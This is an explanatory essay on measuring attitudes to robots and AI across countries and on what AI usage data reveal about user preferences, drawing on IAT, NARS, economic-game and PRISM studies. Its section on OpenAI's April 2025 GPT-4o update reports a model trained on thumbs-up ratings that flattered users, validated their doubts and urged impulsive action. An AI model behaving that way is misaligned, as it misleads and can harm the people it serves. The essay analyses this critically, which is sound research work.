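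The published totals for the second experiment, 36.30 for the Japanese and 36.14 for the Dutch, probably contain a misprint. They are almost identical, but the differences on the three parts of the scale add up to about 2 points, with the Dutch more negative, and a gap of that size would fit the reported p value.

Neither result is quite significant by the usual standard, but both are in the same direction, and combining them gives a p value of about 0.01. These samples therefore probably did differ in how they answered. The difference was small, with nationality accounting for only about 2% of the variance in each experiment. It appeared mainly in the questions about emotions in the first experiment and in those about interaction in the second.

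To measure implicit attitudes, Diana and colleagues averaged the robot IAT with its companion test on avatars. The difference between nationalities had a p value of 0.39 in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second, where it came closer to significance than the explicit difference did. The results of the robot IAT alone were contradictory. The Dutch had a stronger preference for humans in the first experiment (0.33 versus 0.19), but the Japanese had a slightly stronger one in the second (0.29 versus 0.25).

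The human faces may have contributed to this reversal, because participants saw faces from their own country in the first experiment and from the other country in the second. If familiar faces are easier to sort, switching to foreign ones should weaken the apparent preference for humans. The Dutch average did fall, but the Japanese average rose, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation. The participants in the second experiment were also older.

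A non-significant result means only that the data are compatible with no difference between two groups, and they may be compatible with a large one too. To show that two groups are practically equal, researchers must choose the smallest difference that would matter and show that the whole plausible range is smaller than that. With a limit of 0.15, the usual cut-off for a slight preference on the IAT, the second experiment just passes, since the 95% range for the Japanese average minus the Dutch one is about −0.06 to 0.14. The first experiment fails, because the Dutch average is higher by between 0.04 and 0.24 before any adjustment for age. The comparison of American and Japanese men passes easily.

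Two measures can be consistent even when only one gives a significant result. In the first experiment, the Dutch were less favourable to robots on both measures before adjustment, by 0.67 standard deviations on the NARS and 0.43 on the robot IAT. Since the IAT is noisier, the underlying differences could have been about the same size.

### When the same score means different things

The clearest difference between the Dutch and Japanese samples was that NARS scores correlated with the robot IAT only among the Dutch. Chance would rarely produce such a contrast in samples of about 160 people each, so at least one measure probably worked differently in the two countries.

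Diana and colleagues suggest that Japanese participants may have seen so many kinds of robot that they imagined different ones during the questionnaire from those in the IAT, or that they may have wanted to seem as friendly to robots as their country is supposed to be. The uneven dropout is another possible cause.

Comparing average scores across countries requires measurement invariance, which means that a scale works the same way in each country. Researchers usually test for it in three steps, checking that the same questions group together in each country, that each question is as closely related to the underlying attitude in one country as in another, and that people with the same attitude give the same average answer to each question wherever they live. If a scale passes the first two steps but fails the third, researchers can study how the attitude relates to other things within each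 country but shouldn't compare the countries' averages.

Two people who feel the same about robots might respond differently to the statement about feeling nervous operating a robot in front of other people. If mistakes in public are more embarrassing in one person's country, that person might answer 4 instead of 3, which would raise their average across the six interaction questions by 0.17. The part of the scale about emotions has only three questions, so a one-point shift on one of them would raise the average by 0.33, nearly the whole gap of 0.35 between Japan and Germany in Bartneck and colleagues' study.

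Translation can cause such shifts. Bartneck and colleagues translated the NARS from Japanese into six languages, then translated each version back and revised it. This should catch a sentence whose meaning has changed, but not necessarily one that has become slightly stronger or weaker. The answer options can also differ in strength. *Negative Attitudes Towards Robots Scale (NARS) Translations*, which Bartneck posted online, includes the Japanese version from an earlier study. The second of its five answer options means something like "not so much", while English questionnaires often have the firmer "disagree" in that position.

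A Polish study provides direct evidence that the NARS doesn't have the same structure everywhere. Pochwatko, Giger and colleagues gave a Polish translation to 213 people and settled on two groups of questions instead of three, as reported in *Polish version of the negative attitude toward robots scale (NARS-PL)*. A researcher who compared Polish and Japanese scores on the original three parts would be comparing attitudes that may not be separate in Poland. The scale was also used in the US long before Xia and LeTendre set out to test whether it was useful there, in *Robots for Future Classrooms* (2020).

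Checking for invariance takes more people than most robot studies have had. Talik, Talik and Grassini (2025) tested a short scale of attitudes to AI on 511 people in Poland, 300 in the US and 230 in the UK. Bartneck and colleagues, who had 41 Dutch participants, reported that answers to their questions were fairly consistent with each other across the whole sample, but a scale can be consistent within every country and still not be comparable between them.

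Timed tests don't avoid the problem. An IAT also needs translated words, and its pictures may be more familiar in one country than in another. MacDorman and colleagues sensibly used silhouettes so that everyone saw the same human figures and couldn't identify their race. But the silhouettes didn't correct for differences in familiarity with robots, which the Osaka staff had seen much more of.

### What is in the picture?

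The choice of pictures matters even more for AI, which usually has no body to photograph. Fietta, Zecchinato and colleagues (2022), in *Dissociation between Users' Explicit and Implicit Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence*, gave an IAT and a questionnaire to 829 people from several continents. They matched each picture of AI with a human one: a pizza-delivery drone with a delivery boy, a driverless car with a driver, a war drone with a soldier, a voice assistant with a telephone operator, and an automated production line with production workers.

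On the IAT, 77% of participants favoured humans, although 70% said they had a positive opinion of AI. The researchers classed each person's IAT result and stated opinion as positive, neutral or negative, and the two differed for 87% of people. They called this a dissociation and attributed it to unconscious bias.

The 87% is much less informative than it seems. It includes people who were neutral on one measure and positive or negative on the other. Only 442 of the 829 people, or 53%, had results that pointed in opposite directions. More importantly, the 87% can't show how people's explicit and implicit attitudes are related, because it follows almost entirely from the two overall distributions. Most results were positive on one measure and negative on the other, so about 87% of people would have fallen into different categories even if the two measures had been unrelated, and about 88% if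 the measures had ranked everyone in exactly the same order.

The two averages did fall on opposite sides of their neutral points. But the opinion question was about AI in general, while the IAT compared particular machines with the people they might replace, so someone could sincerely approve of AI and still prefer a delivery boy to a drone. Fietta and colleagues acknowledge that all their pictures showed AI replacing people, and suggest that future studies ask people to rate AI against humans at the same tasks.

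The picture of the war drone probably had only a small direct effect. Suppose half of the 40 trials in a block are pictures and each of the ten pictures appears twice. If people take an extra 300 milliseconds to sort the war drone when AI shares a key with good words, the block's average rises by 15 milliseconds (2 × 300 / 40). With a standard deviation of 250 milliseconds, this would add 0.06 to the D score. The picture of a soldier might cancel some of that by slowing people down when humans share a key with good words.

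The pictures could have a larger effect by shaping what participants take "AI" to mean. After sorting a war drone and an automated factory several times, participants may think of AI as machines that kill people or take their jobs. Pictures of a cancer scan or a translation app might bring something else to mind and change the whole score. Researchers could test this by giving random halves of a sample different sets of pictures, much as pollsters test two wordings of a question. The data are also from the winter of 2020–21, before ChatGPT, when few people would have thought of AI as something to chat with.

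### Does any of this predict what people do?

No study seems to show that a robot IAT predicts whether people go on to use a robot. MacDorman, Diana, Fietta and their colleagues didn't record later use. The nearest evidence is from Vasudevan, who correlated the pleasantness IAT with participants' past experience of robots, including how often they had built or programmed one. The correlations were −0.05 in Japan and −0.02 in the US. People's stated preference for robots over humans was slightly more strongly correlated with that experience, at 0.15 in Japan and 0.13 in the US.

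Fietta and colleagues found that people who worked in AI had more favourable IAT scores than other participants, though occupation accounted for only about 3% of the variance. Even this small difference is hard to interpret, because working in AI could be a cause or a result of liking it. *Testing Implicit Attitudes Toward Prospective Military Reconnaissance Robots* (2025) describes an IAT adapted to two remotely piloted machines. This might allow a more useful test, because soldiers have to decide quickly whether to rely on such robots, and researchers could check whether the scores predict those decisions.

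Researchers can also compare behaviour between countries. For *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues recruited 600 people in Japan to play games for money with either a human or an AI, and compared them with 604 Americans from an earlier study. In one game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player, who then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. A second player who chooses the equal split gives up 30 points, worth ¥60 in the Japanese study. The second player already knows that the first has cooperated, so a selfish choice can't be a defence against being cheated.

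When the partner was human, 66% of the Japanese and 75% of the Americans in this position chose the fair split, a difference that was not significant. When the partner was an AI, 56% of the Japanese and 34% of the Americans did so. The drop was 10 percentage points in Japan and 41 in the US, and the difference between these drops was significant.

The evidence from the other game was weaker. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time, and each earns more by being selfish if the other cooperates. Americans cooperated less with an AI than with a human (36% versus 49%), while Japanese participants cooperated with both at almost the same rate. But among people who expected their partner to cooperate, the difference between the countries was not significant.

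Karpus and colleagues state in their abstract that the tendency to exploit cooperative machines "is absent in Japan". This is another case of treating a non-significant result as proof of no difference. Across both games, 69% of the relevant Japanese participants cooperated with humans and 61% with AI. If the true rate with humans was 69%, the 95% range for AI runs from about 48% to 73%. The researchers calculate that their study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. The data support the claim that exploitation is less common in Japan, at least in the first game, but not the claim that it is absent.

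This is still the best evidence that the countries differ in more than their answers, because people gave up money to treat a machine fairly. Cultural differences in how people answer questionnaires can't explain that, but differences between the samples might. The researchers collected the American data earlier and recruited the Japanese participants from an online job site, and nearly half of the Japanese participants who started didn't finish. The Japanese participants may also have treated the AI fairly without liking it, because they were following a general rule about fairness, worrying about how they looked, or imagining a person who would benefit from the AI's points.

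To explore the reasons, the researchers asked people after the game how they felt. Among those who had exploited an AI, the Japanese reported more guilt than the Americans, an average of 2.5 against 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. LMU's press release, *Philosophy* (2025), attributes the national difference to guilt, but the paper treats this only as a possible explanation. The ratings are answers to a questionnaire, so they may not be comparable between countries. They also came after the decision and leave out everyone who cooperated, including anyone who did so to avoid feeling guilty.

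In the press release, Karpus speculates that driverless taxis could become common in Tokyo long before Berlin, London or New York, because people there would be less inclined to take advantage of them. That assumes drivers would treat a taxi as the players treated an AI partner. They may not, because nobody benefited from the AI's points in the game, whereas cutting in front of a driverless taxi may delay its passenger. Karpus and colleagues cite research in which people shared more with a computer when they knew its winnings went to a person, so Americans might be kinder to a taxi with someone inside.

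## What does people's use of AI reveal about what they want?

When players give up money to treat an AI fairly, their choice is evidence of what they want. Economists have inferred preferences from choices since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed the method. In its simplest version, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who picks one option when another is available must find the first at least as good as the second. Someone who observed enough of a person's choices could work out how that person ranks all the options without asking.

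Much of AI training also depends on the idea that people's choices reveal what they want. Smart and colleagues trace training on human feedback to revealed preference theory. If the theory's assumptions are wrong for AI users, the training has a problem that more data won't fix.

### From a choice to a want

An observer can infer what a person wants from a choice only if the observer knows what the options were and can assume that the person understood them, could choose freely among them and wasn't acting on impulse. Often, none of these four conditions holds when people use AI.

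Someone who gives a thumbs-up to a confident but wrong answer wanted a correct one and thought they had it. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) describes a similar mistake among workers who put their retirement savings into their employer's shares. In surveys, workers on average rated those shares as less risky than a diversified fund, so buying them may reflect confusion rather than a taste for risk. People can correct such mistakes if they get feedback, as when someone learns to pay bills on time after being charged a late fee. A programmer soon finds out that a chatbot's code doesn't run, but a tenant may never learn that a chatbot's summary of their lease left out a deadline.

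People's choices can be poor evidence of what they want because people tend to accept whatever they are given. Beshears and colleagues report on four companies that changed the default for their retirement plans. After six months, 25–43% of new employees had joined when they had to opt in, while 86–96% were in the plan when the companies enrolled them automatically. That gap is too large to reflect a difference in what employees wanted.

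AI apps have default models too. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, were still using GPT-4o every day shortly before OpenAI retired it in February 2026. Many of the other 99.9% were probably using whichever model the app opened with, rather than choosing a newer model after comparing them. After the retirement, a count of daily users would not distinguish GPT-4o devotees who stayed with ChatGPT from people who were happy with its successor.

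An example from Beshears and colleagues shows how impulse can reverse a choice. Suppose solving a problem unaided takes a student 4 units of effort and later brings 6 units of benefit, and the student counts anything that isn't immediate at half its value. When planning next week's work, the student values solving the problem at −2 + 3 = 1 and decides to do it. When the time comes, the effort is immediate, so the value falls to −4 + 3 = −1. The student then asks a chatbot for the solution, and a usage log would record that request but not the earlier plan to work unaided.

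The last assumption fails whenever the record leaves out the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a polite dinner guest who declines the last piece of fruit, an apple, but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. An observer who didn't know what was in the bowl might conclude that the guest disliked apples. Similarly, a record of someone talking to a chatbot about a bereavement at three in the morning doesn't show whether they preferred it to a friend or had no friend who was awake.

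Even if all four assumptions hold, the AI may have helped to create the preference. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences by interacting with AI. So a developer who only counts satisfied preferences can't tell whether an assistant respects what users want or has changed what they want.

### The records that developers keep

| Record | What it captures | Known alternative |
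|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Reaction to one reply, from users who bother to rate it | None |
| Side-by-side vote | Which of two replies a user prefers | The other reply |
| Return visits | Whether and how often a user comes back | None |
| Split test | How users behave when randomly given one of two versions | The other version, which those users don't see |
| Conversation log | What users ask for and say | Usually none |

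Side-by-side votes come closest to what the theory requires. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) write in the Wall Street Journal report *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* that ChatGPT asked users millions of times a day to compare two responses. The strength of split tests, also called A/B tests, is that chance decides who gets which version. A difference in return visits that is too large to be luck must therefore be due to the version, though the test doesn't show why people came back.

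Behaviour has advantages over surveys. A respondent loses nothing by saying that accuracy matters most, whereas someone who relies on a chatbot's tax advice may have to pay a penalty if it is wrong. Records of use are also far more detailed, covering particular replies to particular requests, including situations that no survey designer would think of. After the April 2025 episode described below, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. The company had not made this a primary focus, and it learned about the change from what people did.

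The third advantage is scale. If opinion is evenly divided, a survey of 1,000 people has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. With a million independent votes it is 0.05 points, so a developer could detect a preference of 50.2% to 49.8%. More votes don't remove errors that many users share, such as a weakness for flattery.

### Looking for values in conversation logs

Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude, has studied the values expressed in its conversation logs. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) took a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which Claude's response depended more on interpretation than on facts, then used Claude models to label the values expressed by the user and by Claude.

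For users, the researchers counted only values that people stated. If someone planning a family reunion wrote that it should strengthen family bonds, the researchers would record "family bonds" as a value. They would not infer a concern for poorer relatives if the person was also considering a cheap campsite. They chose this rule to protect users' privacy, and it also avoids much guesswork, but it left 54.9% of the conversations with no user values.

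Authenticity was the most common user value, appearing in 3.8% of conversations, followed by efficiency (2.6%) and clarity (2.2%). It came up most often when people wanted help with marketing, fiction or their careers. Many of them probably wanted text that sounded genuine, which is a preference about writing, not about how an AI should behave.

Accuracy appeared in only 1.4% of conversations, whereas 49% of people asked for truthfulness in the open answers that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed. The categories differ, but the main reason for the gap is probably that people don't request what they take for granted. A developer who ranked values by how often users mention them would therefore put some of the most important ones near the bottom.

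The counts also depend on how researchers instruct the labelling model. When asked to extract users' values, the model detected at least one in 45.1% of conversations. When asked how Claude had responded to users' values, it detected at least one in 64.3%. The second set of instructions may have led the model to count values that users only implied.

Logs are better at showing where values conflict. Huang and colleagues found that Claude supported users' values in 42.7% of conversations and strongly resisted them in 3.0%, typically when people wanted harmful or explicit content. When Claude supported a value that a user had stated, it expressed the same value about a fifth of the time. They leave open whether this is appropriate or sycophantic. Their labels also don't record who mentioned a value first, so some users may have picked up a value from Claude.

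### The update that users preferred

Behavioural data can mislead badly, as OpenAI learned in April 2025 when it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

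During training, GPT-4o wrote responses to prompts, and an automated process scored each response by combining several reward signals, including whether it was correct, safe and likely to please users. Training then made high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

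An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering reply takes the lead once the thumbs signal has more than a third of the weight, although nobody has decided that the model should flatter people.

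OpenAI then ran a split test of the update on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users preferred the responses of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

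The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. Other testers also felt it was slightly off. But OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company launched the update because users had responded well to it.

Those signals seemed to confirm one another, but flattery can inflate all of them. A reply that makes someone feel clever can earn a thumbs-up, win a comparison and bring the person back the next day, even if it encourages them to pursue a terrible business plan. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

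Users' immediate complaints were also behaviour, and they suggested the opposite of what the test had. One user got the chatbot to say that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, so the typical user may not have minded. Some people may also have enjoyed the praise until they learned that everyone was getting it.

Averages can also hide rare but serious harm. After August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people. In a split test with 100,000 users, that would be about 70 people. If they talked to the chatbot for hours every day, their usage would make the new version look more successful.

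A month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. As the MIT Media Lab cautions, this is only a correlation, and lonely people may use chatbots more. Either way, developers can't treat heavy use as a sign that people are doing well.

OpenAI promised to block future launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when split tests looked good, but it kept relying on user signals. Schechner and colleagues report that some staff had warned, before the later GPT-4o updates, that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe. Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* that the company's chief executive told staff in December 2025 to make "better use of user signals" and aim for the top of LM Arena, a public ranking based on side-by-side votes.

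### Engagement against stated preference

The GPT-4o case doesn't show whether the people who kept coming back would have said they wanted those replies. Social media allows a more direct test, because researchers can ask people about the posts an algorithm picked for them.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now X, for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. At the time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would reply, repost, linger for two minutes or engage in other ways. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers added the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all of these tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

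Overall, people rated the algorithm's choices 0.06 standard deviations higher than tweets shown in date order. If ratings followed a bell curve, a tweet picked by the algorithm would be rated higher than a recent one about 52% of the time. For political tweets, people rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower, so on the same assumption its picks would be rated higher about 45% of the time. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform.

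The most likely explanation is anger. The political tweets the algorithm chose expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations more), and its tweets in general made people feel worse about their political opponents. Angry posts hold people's attention even when they would rather not see them. The overall result still slightly favoured the algorithm, so engagement is some evidence of what people want. But it was misleading about politics, where a mistake probably matters most to other people.

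Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline based on what people said they wanted, using each person's ten highest-rated tweets from the roughly 20 available. It contained less anger and hostility, but nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. It also included fewer tweets from the other side. Someone who thinks carefully about what to read may choose to hear only from allies, so a considered preference can conflict with a public value such as exposure to opposing views.

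This result is limited because the algorithm had supplied about half the tweets in the pool. People might have welcomed civil posts from the other side if there had been more of them. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of less hostile ones, the timeline had far fewer attacks on opponents and no longer showed people more of their own side.

### A model with two selves

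Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain mathematically how people can spend more time on something and get less out of it. They compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, even though the guest is hoping somebody will take the bowl away.

In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user sees a series of items, such as videos, though an item could also be a chatbot's reply. Each item has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive self, which then automatically moves on to the next item. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. The time an item takes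 would be worth 1 if spent elsewhere.

A visit then has two phases. The first lasts an average of 1/(1 − q) items, each with a net value of v − 1. In the second, the reflective self is finished but the impulsive self carries on for an average of p/(1 − p) more items, each with a net value of −1. A visit therefore has an average length of 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p) items and an average net value of (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p).

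Suppose a platform starts with v = 3, q = 0.8 and p = 0, and then changes its content in one of four ways:

| Content | v | q | p | Items per visit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Harder to put down | 3 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 |
| Even harder to put down | 3 | 0.8 | 0.91 | 15 | 0 |
| Padded out | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

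Three of the changes double the length of a visit, but one doubles the visit's value and the other two halve it. The platform can't tell these changes apart by visit length alone. If it keeps making its content harder to put down, visits get longer until their net value reaches zero. Beyond that point, users decide on reflection to stop visiting altogether, so engagement rises steadily and then collapses.

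Padding does damage even when people aren't acting on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A chatbot that takes ten exchanges to fix a spreadsheet instead of two would also look popular.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model that the platform is trying to make users happy, so removing the profit motive wouldn't solve the problem. But they also prove that maximising engagement gives users nearly the best possible result if nothing on offer is very hard to put down and everything has roughly the same value per item. A tool for formatting references might meet those conditions, but a companion chatbot probably wouldn't.

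They suggest using surveys to find out which situation a platform is in. For example, the platform could ask people how long they had wanted to stay. If they wanted to see 5 items but saw 10, the unwanted 5 correspond to a p of 0.83. Even a small survey could show whether the platform should trust its much larger record of engagement. The platform shouldn't aim to eliminate unwanted use, however, because some of what makes content hard to put down may also make it more enjoyable.

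One weakness of the model is that it assumes the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. *Debiasing or regularisation?* describes how economists once agreed that people's choices were consistent enough to measure their welfare, until behavioural research undermined that view. Inconsistent choices don't imply that a consistent set of true preferences lies underneath. Someone may tell a survey that an evening spent joking with a chatbot was a waste of time because that sounds respectable, when they may have been right to enjoy it.

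### People who leave no record

Usage data also gives the most weight to those who use AI the most. If 10% of users leave ten ratings each and the rest leave one, the 10% supply 53% of the ratings. A developer can correct for that by weighting each person equally, but this doesn't recover the views of people who never rate anything or who have stopped using the product. If users leave because a chatbot flatters them, for example, later ratings will overrepresent those who like the flattery.

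Many more people never appear in usage data. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, only about a tenth of the world's population. Some non-users avoid AI on principle, and that choice deserves as much attention as a thumbs-up. But a company's logs can't distinguish them from people who have no internet access, have no use for a chatbot or have never heard of AI.

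AI also affects people other than its users, such as job applicants whose CVs an employer screens with AI, or the families of people who become attached to a chatbot. In Hegemann and colleagues' email example, the professor can rate the assistant's reply to the student, but the student can't.

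## Do people choose what they say they want from AI?

Survey respondents asked for truthfulness far more often than Claude's users mentioned accuracy, but these were different people, so the contrast can't show whether anyone acts against their own stated wishes. Researchers can only find that out by asking people what they want and then watching what the same people choose.

The largest dataset of this kind is PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023, 1,500 participants born in 75 countries first used sliders to rate how strongly they agreed that an AI should have certain traits, such as being factual, safe or creative. They also wrote the short instructions for an AI that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale later analysed. Then they held about six conversations with chatbots: two on anything they liked, two on their values and two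 on something controversial where they lived. Up to four AI models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. After each conversation, participants rated how well their favourite answer had done on the traits from the survey, and how much each trait had influenced their choice.

Kirk and colleagues found that these reasons for choosing an answer were only weakly correlated with the priorities people had stated in the survey. But the reasons are also self-reports, and people may be wrong about why they liked an answer, so the ratings are better evidence of what they rewarded.

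### What the ratings rewarded

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 of these rated answers from 1,396 people. They compared only answers that the same person had received to the same message. If one participant rates four answers 90, 80, 70 and 60, and a stricter one rates four answers 50, 40, 30 and 20, subtracting each set's average turns both into +15, +5, −5 and −15. This removes the effects of the rater's generosity and the question's difficulty. The researchers then estimated how strongly 12 features of the text were associated with ratings, controlling for the model that wrote each answer and the answer's position on the screen.

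Length had the strongest association with scores. Answers that were one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, even though Kirk's team had told the models to stay within 50 words. Relevance to the message was associated with an increase of 3.69 points, lists and headings with an increase of 1.93, and refusals and phrases such as "as an AI" with a decrease of 2.14. Length wasn't assigned at random, so the longer answers may also have been better in ways that the 12 features didn't capture. Even if people did prefer length itself, they weren't contradicting themselves, because the survey had no question about length.

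Chen and colleagues converted the slider positions into priorities, because someone who puts every slider at 95 hasn't expressed a preference for factual answers over creative ones. They measured each position from the person's own average, in units of that person's standard deviation. They then checked whether people who gave a trait higher priority also rewarded it more in their ratings.

The result depended on how they measured the trait. One method used a feature of the text as a proxy, such as the number of numerals and capitalised words for "factual and informative". Another used the reputation of the model that wrote the answer, meaning how well other participants thought its answers did on that trait. The last two columns of the table show how many extra points a person gave for a one-standard-deviation increase in the trait if their priority for it was one standard deviation higher.

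| Trait | Average importance (0–100) | Extra points, by text feature | Extra points, by model's reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 89.6 | 0.40 | 1.50 |
| Factual and informative | 88.7 | −0.36 | 0.71 |
| Well written and coherent | 86.8 | −0.20 | 1.43 |
| Safe | 80.5 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Covers several viewpoints | 76.0 | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Creative and inspiring | 69.8 | −0.07 | 0.31 |
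| Reflects my values | 54.2 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

When the researchers used text features, stated priorities had no clear relationship with ratings for any of the seven traits, and the average was 0.00. When they used reputations, the average was 0.85, and only creativity and values showed no clear relationship. The result for values is unsurprising, because a model that reflects other people's values may not reflect a particular user's.

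The text features were probably poor measures of the traits. An answer full of names and dates can still be wrong, and the count of numbers and capitalised words was almost unrelated to how factual participants found an answer. Reputations were also imperfect measures, because models that did well on one trait tended to do well on all of them. But when Chen and colleagues matched each priority with reputations for a different trait, the average effect fell from 0.93 (in a version of the analysis that used reputations alone) to −0.06. This is good evidence that people rewarded the particular traits they had said they cared about.

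But the effect is very small. A person whose priority for factual answers is one standard deviation higher than another's gives only 0.71 extra points to a model with a correspondingly better reputation for factuality. The best and worst answers in a typical conversation were 52 points apart. The researchers also added the comparison between text features and reputations after writing their analysis plan, so it needs repeating on new data.

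Participants' comments on their conversations were more informative, at least on length. Some participants used them to ask for shorter or longer answers. Those who had asked for shorter answers when commenting on their other conversations favoured longer answers less, and the estimates imply that someone who asked for shorter answers every time would have roughly no preference for longer ones. The pattern also appeared, more weakly, when Chen and colleagues used only comments from earlier conversations. Oddly, comments on a conversation had no detectable relationship with the ratings in that conversation. The size of the effect is uncertain because the rules used to find these requests missed about four-fifths of them.

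Participants who said they chose an answer because it was factual usually also rated it as factual, but they tended to see longer answers as more factual. Their reason could honestly describe how the answer seemed to them, even if its length partly caused that impression.

### Does it help to know the person?

Chen and colleagues used PRISM to test whether a person's stated priorities help predict which answers they will prefer, which is the practical question for a developer. A statistical model trained on other people's ratings, with no personal information, put 65.8% of pairs of answers in the order that a new person had rated them. They tried four ways of adding the person's stated priorities, and none detectably improved the predictions.

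The person's past ratings didn't clearly help either. Adding the person's written comments improved accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, or about one more correct pair in 770, and was the only addition with a 95% range entirely above zero. Switching to a more flexible statistical model, still without any personal information, improved accuracy by 1.11 points, or about one more correct pair in 90.

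People still differ in what they want. The average weight on length was 0.23, in units of each person's own spread of ratings, and people's stable weights varied around that average with a standard deviation of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers, other things being equal. But six conversations were far too few to identify these people. When the researchers estimated each person's feature weights from two random halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02.

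Collecting more choices from each person would probably help predict what they prefer. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people about their reading habits and tastes, then asked each to choose between 100 pairs of short literary passages. Models trained on 90 of a person's choices predicted that person's other choices with 75.8% accuracy, and 15 choices were enough for about 70%. The survey answers were of limited use. Some questions didn't suit the task, since it is hard to tell from a 150-word extract whether a story has a gripping plot. The readers also agreed little with one another, so personal data may be more useful for fiction than for most of what people ask a chatbot.

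In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested personalised models on the people who had supplied the training data. In September 2025, 530 PRISM participants returned to talk to four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which. When they compared the opening replies, they preferred the version trained on their own PRISM ratings in 31.8% of trials, the one trained on everyone's ratings in 28.5%, and the standard version in 22.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on a varied group of people, and the extra benefit of personal training was only borderline significant.

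The fourth version received a written description of the user instead, and people chose it in only 17.7% of trials. This is weaker evidence against stated preferences than it seems, because for about half the participants the description contained only demographic details such as age and gender. For the rest, it also drew on their past ratings and on what they had said they wanted. This version also wrote the shortest replies, and once the researchers adjusted for length, people were no longer significantly less likely to choose it than the standard version.

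### Telling an AI agent or showing it

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, ran a cleaner comparison than PRISM, where the survey and the ratings differed in many ways at once. They had 267 Americans choose between two lotteries 13 times, then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them, with their earlier choices still visible. Participants then made 13 new choices between similar lotteries. The researchers gave one agent a person's first 13 choices and another the written instructions, and checked how often each predicted the new choices. Participants had a reason to take both tasks seriously, because a decision by one of the agents could determine their bonus.

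The agent that saw the choices was right 74% of the time, compared with 71% for the agent that read the instructions. The difference is statistically reliable but amounts to less than half a question out of 13. An agent with no information about the person was right 65% of the time, so seeing the choices added 9 percentage points and reading the instructions added 6.

The two agents gave different predictions on 25% of the questions. Each question had two options, so exactly one agent was right whenever they disagreed. Given the overall gap of 3 points, the agent that saw the choices must have been right in about 56% of the disagreements (0.25 × (0.56 − 0.44) = 0.03), slightly better than chance.

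Collecting enough choices also takes little effort. An agent that saw only two of a person's choices did as well as the one that read the instructions, provided the choices were informative. Two easy choices, where nearly everyone picks the same lottery, raised accuracy only to 68%.

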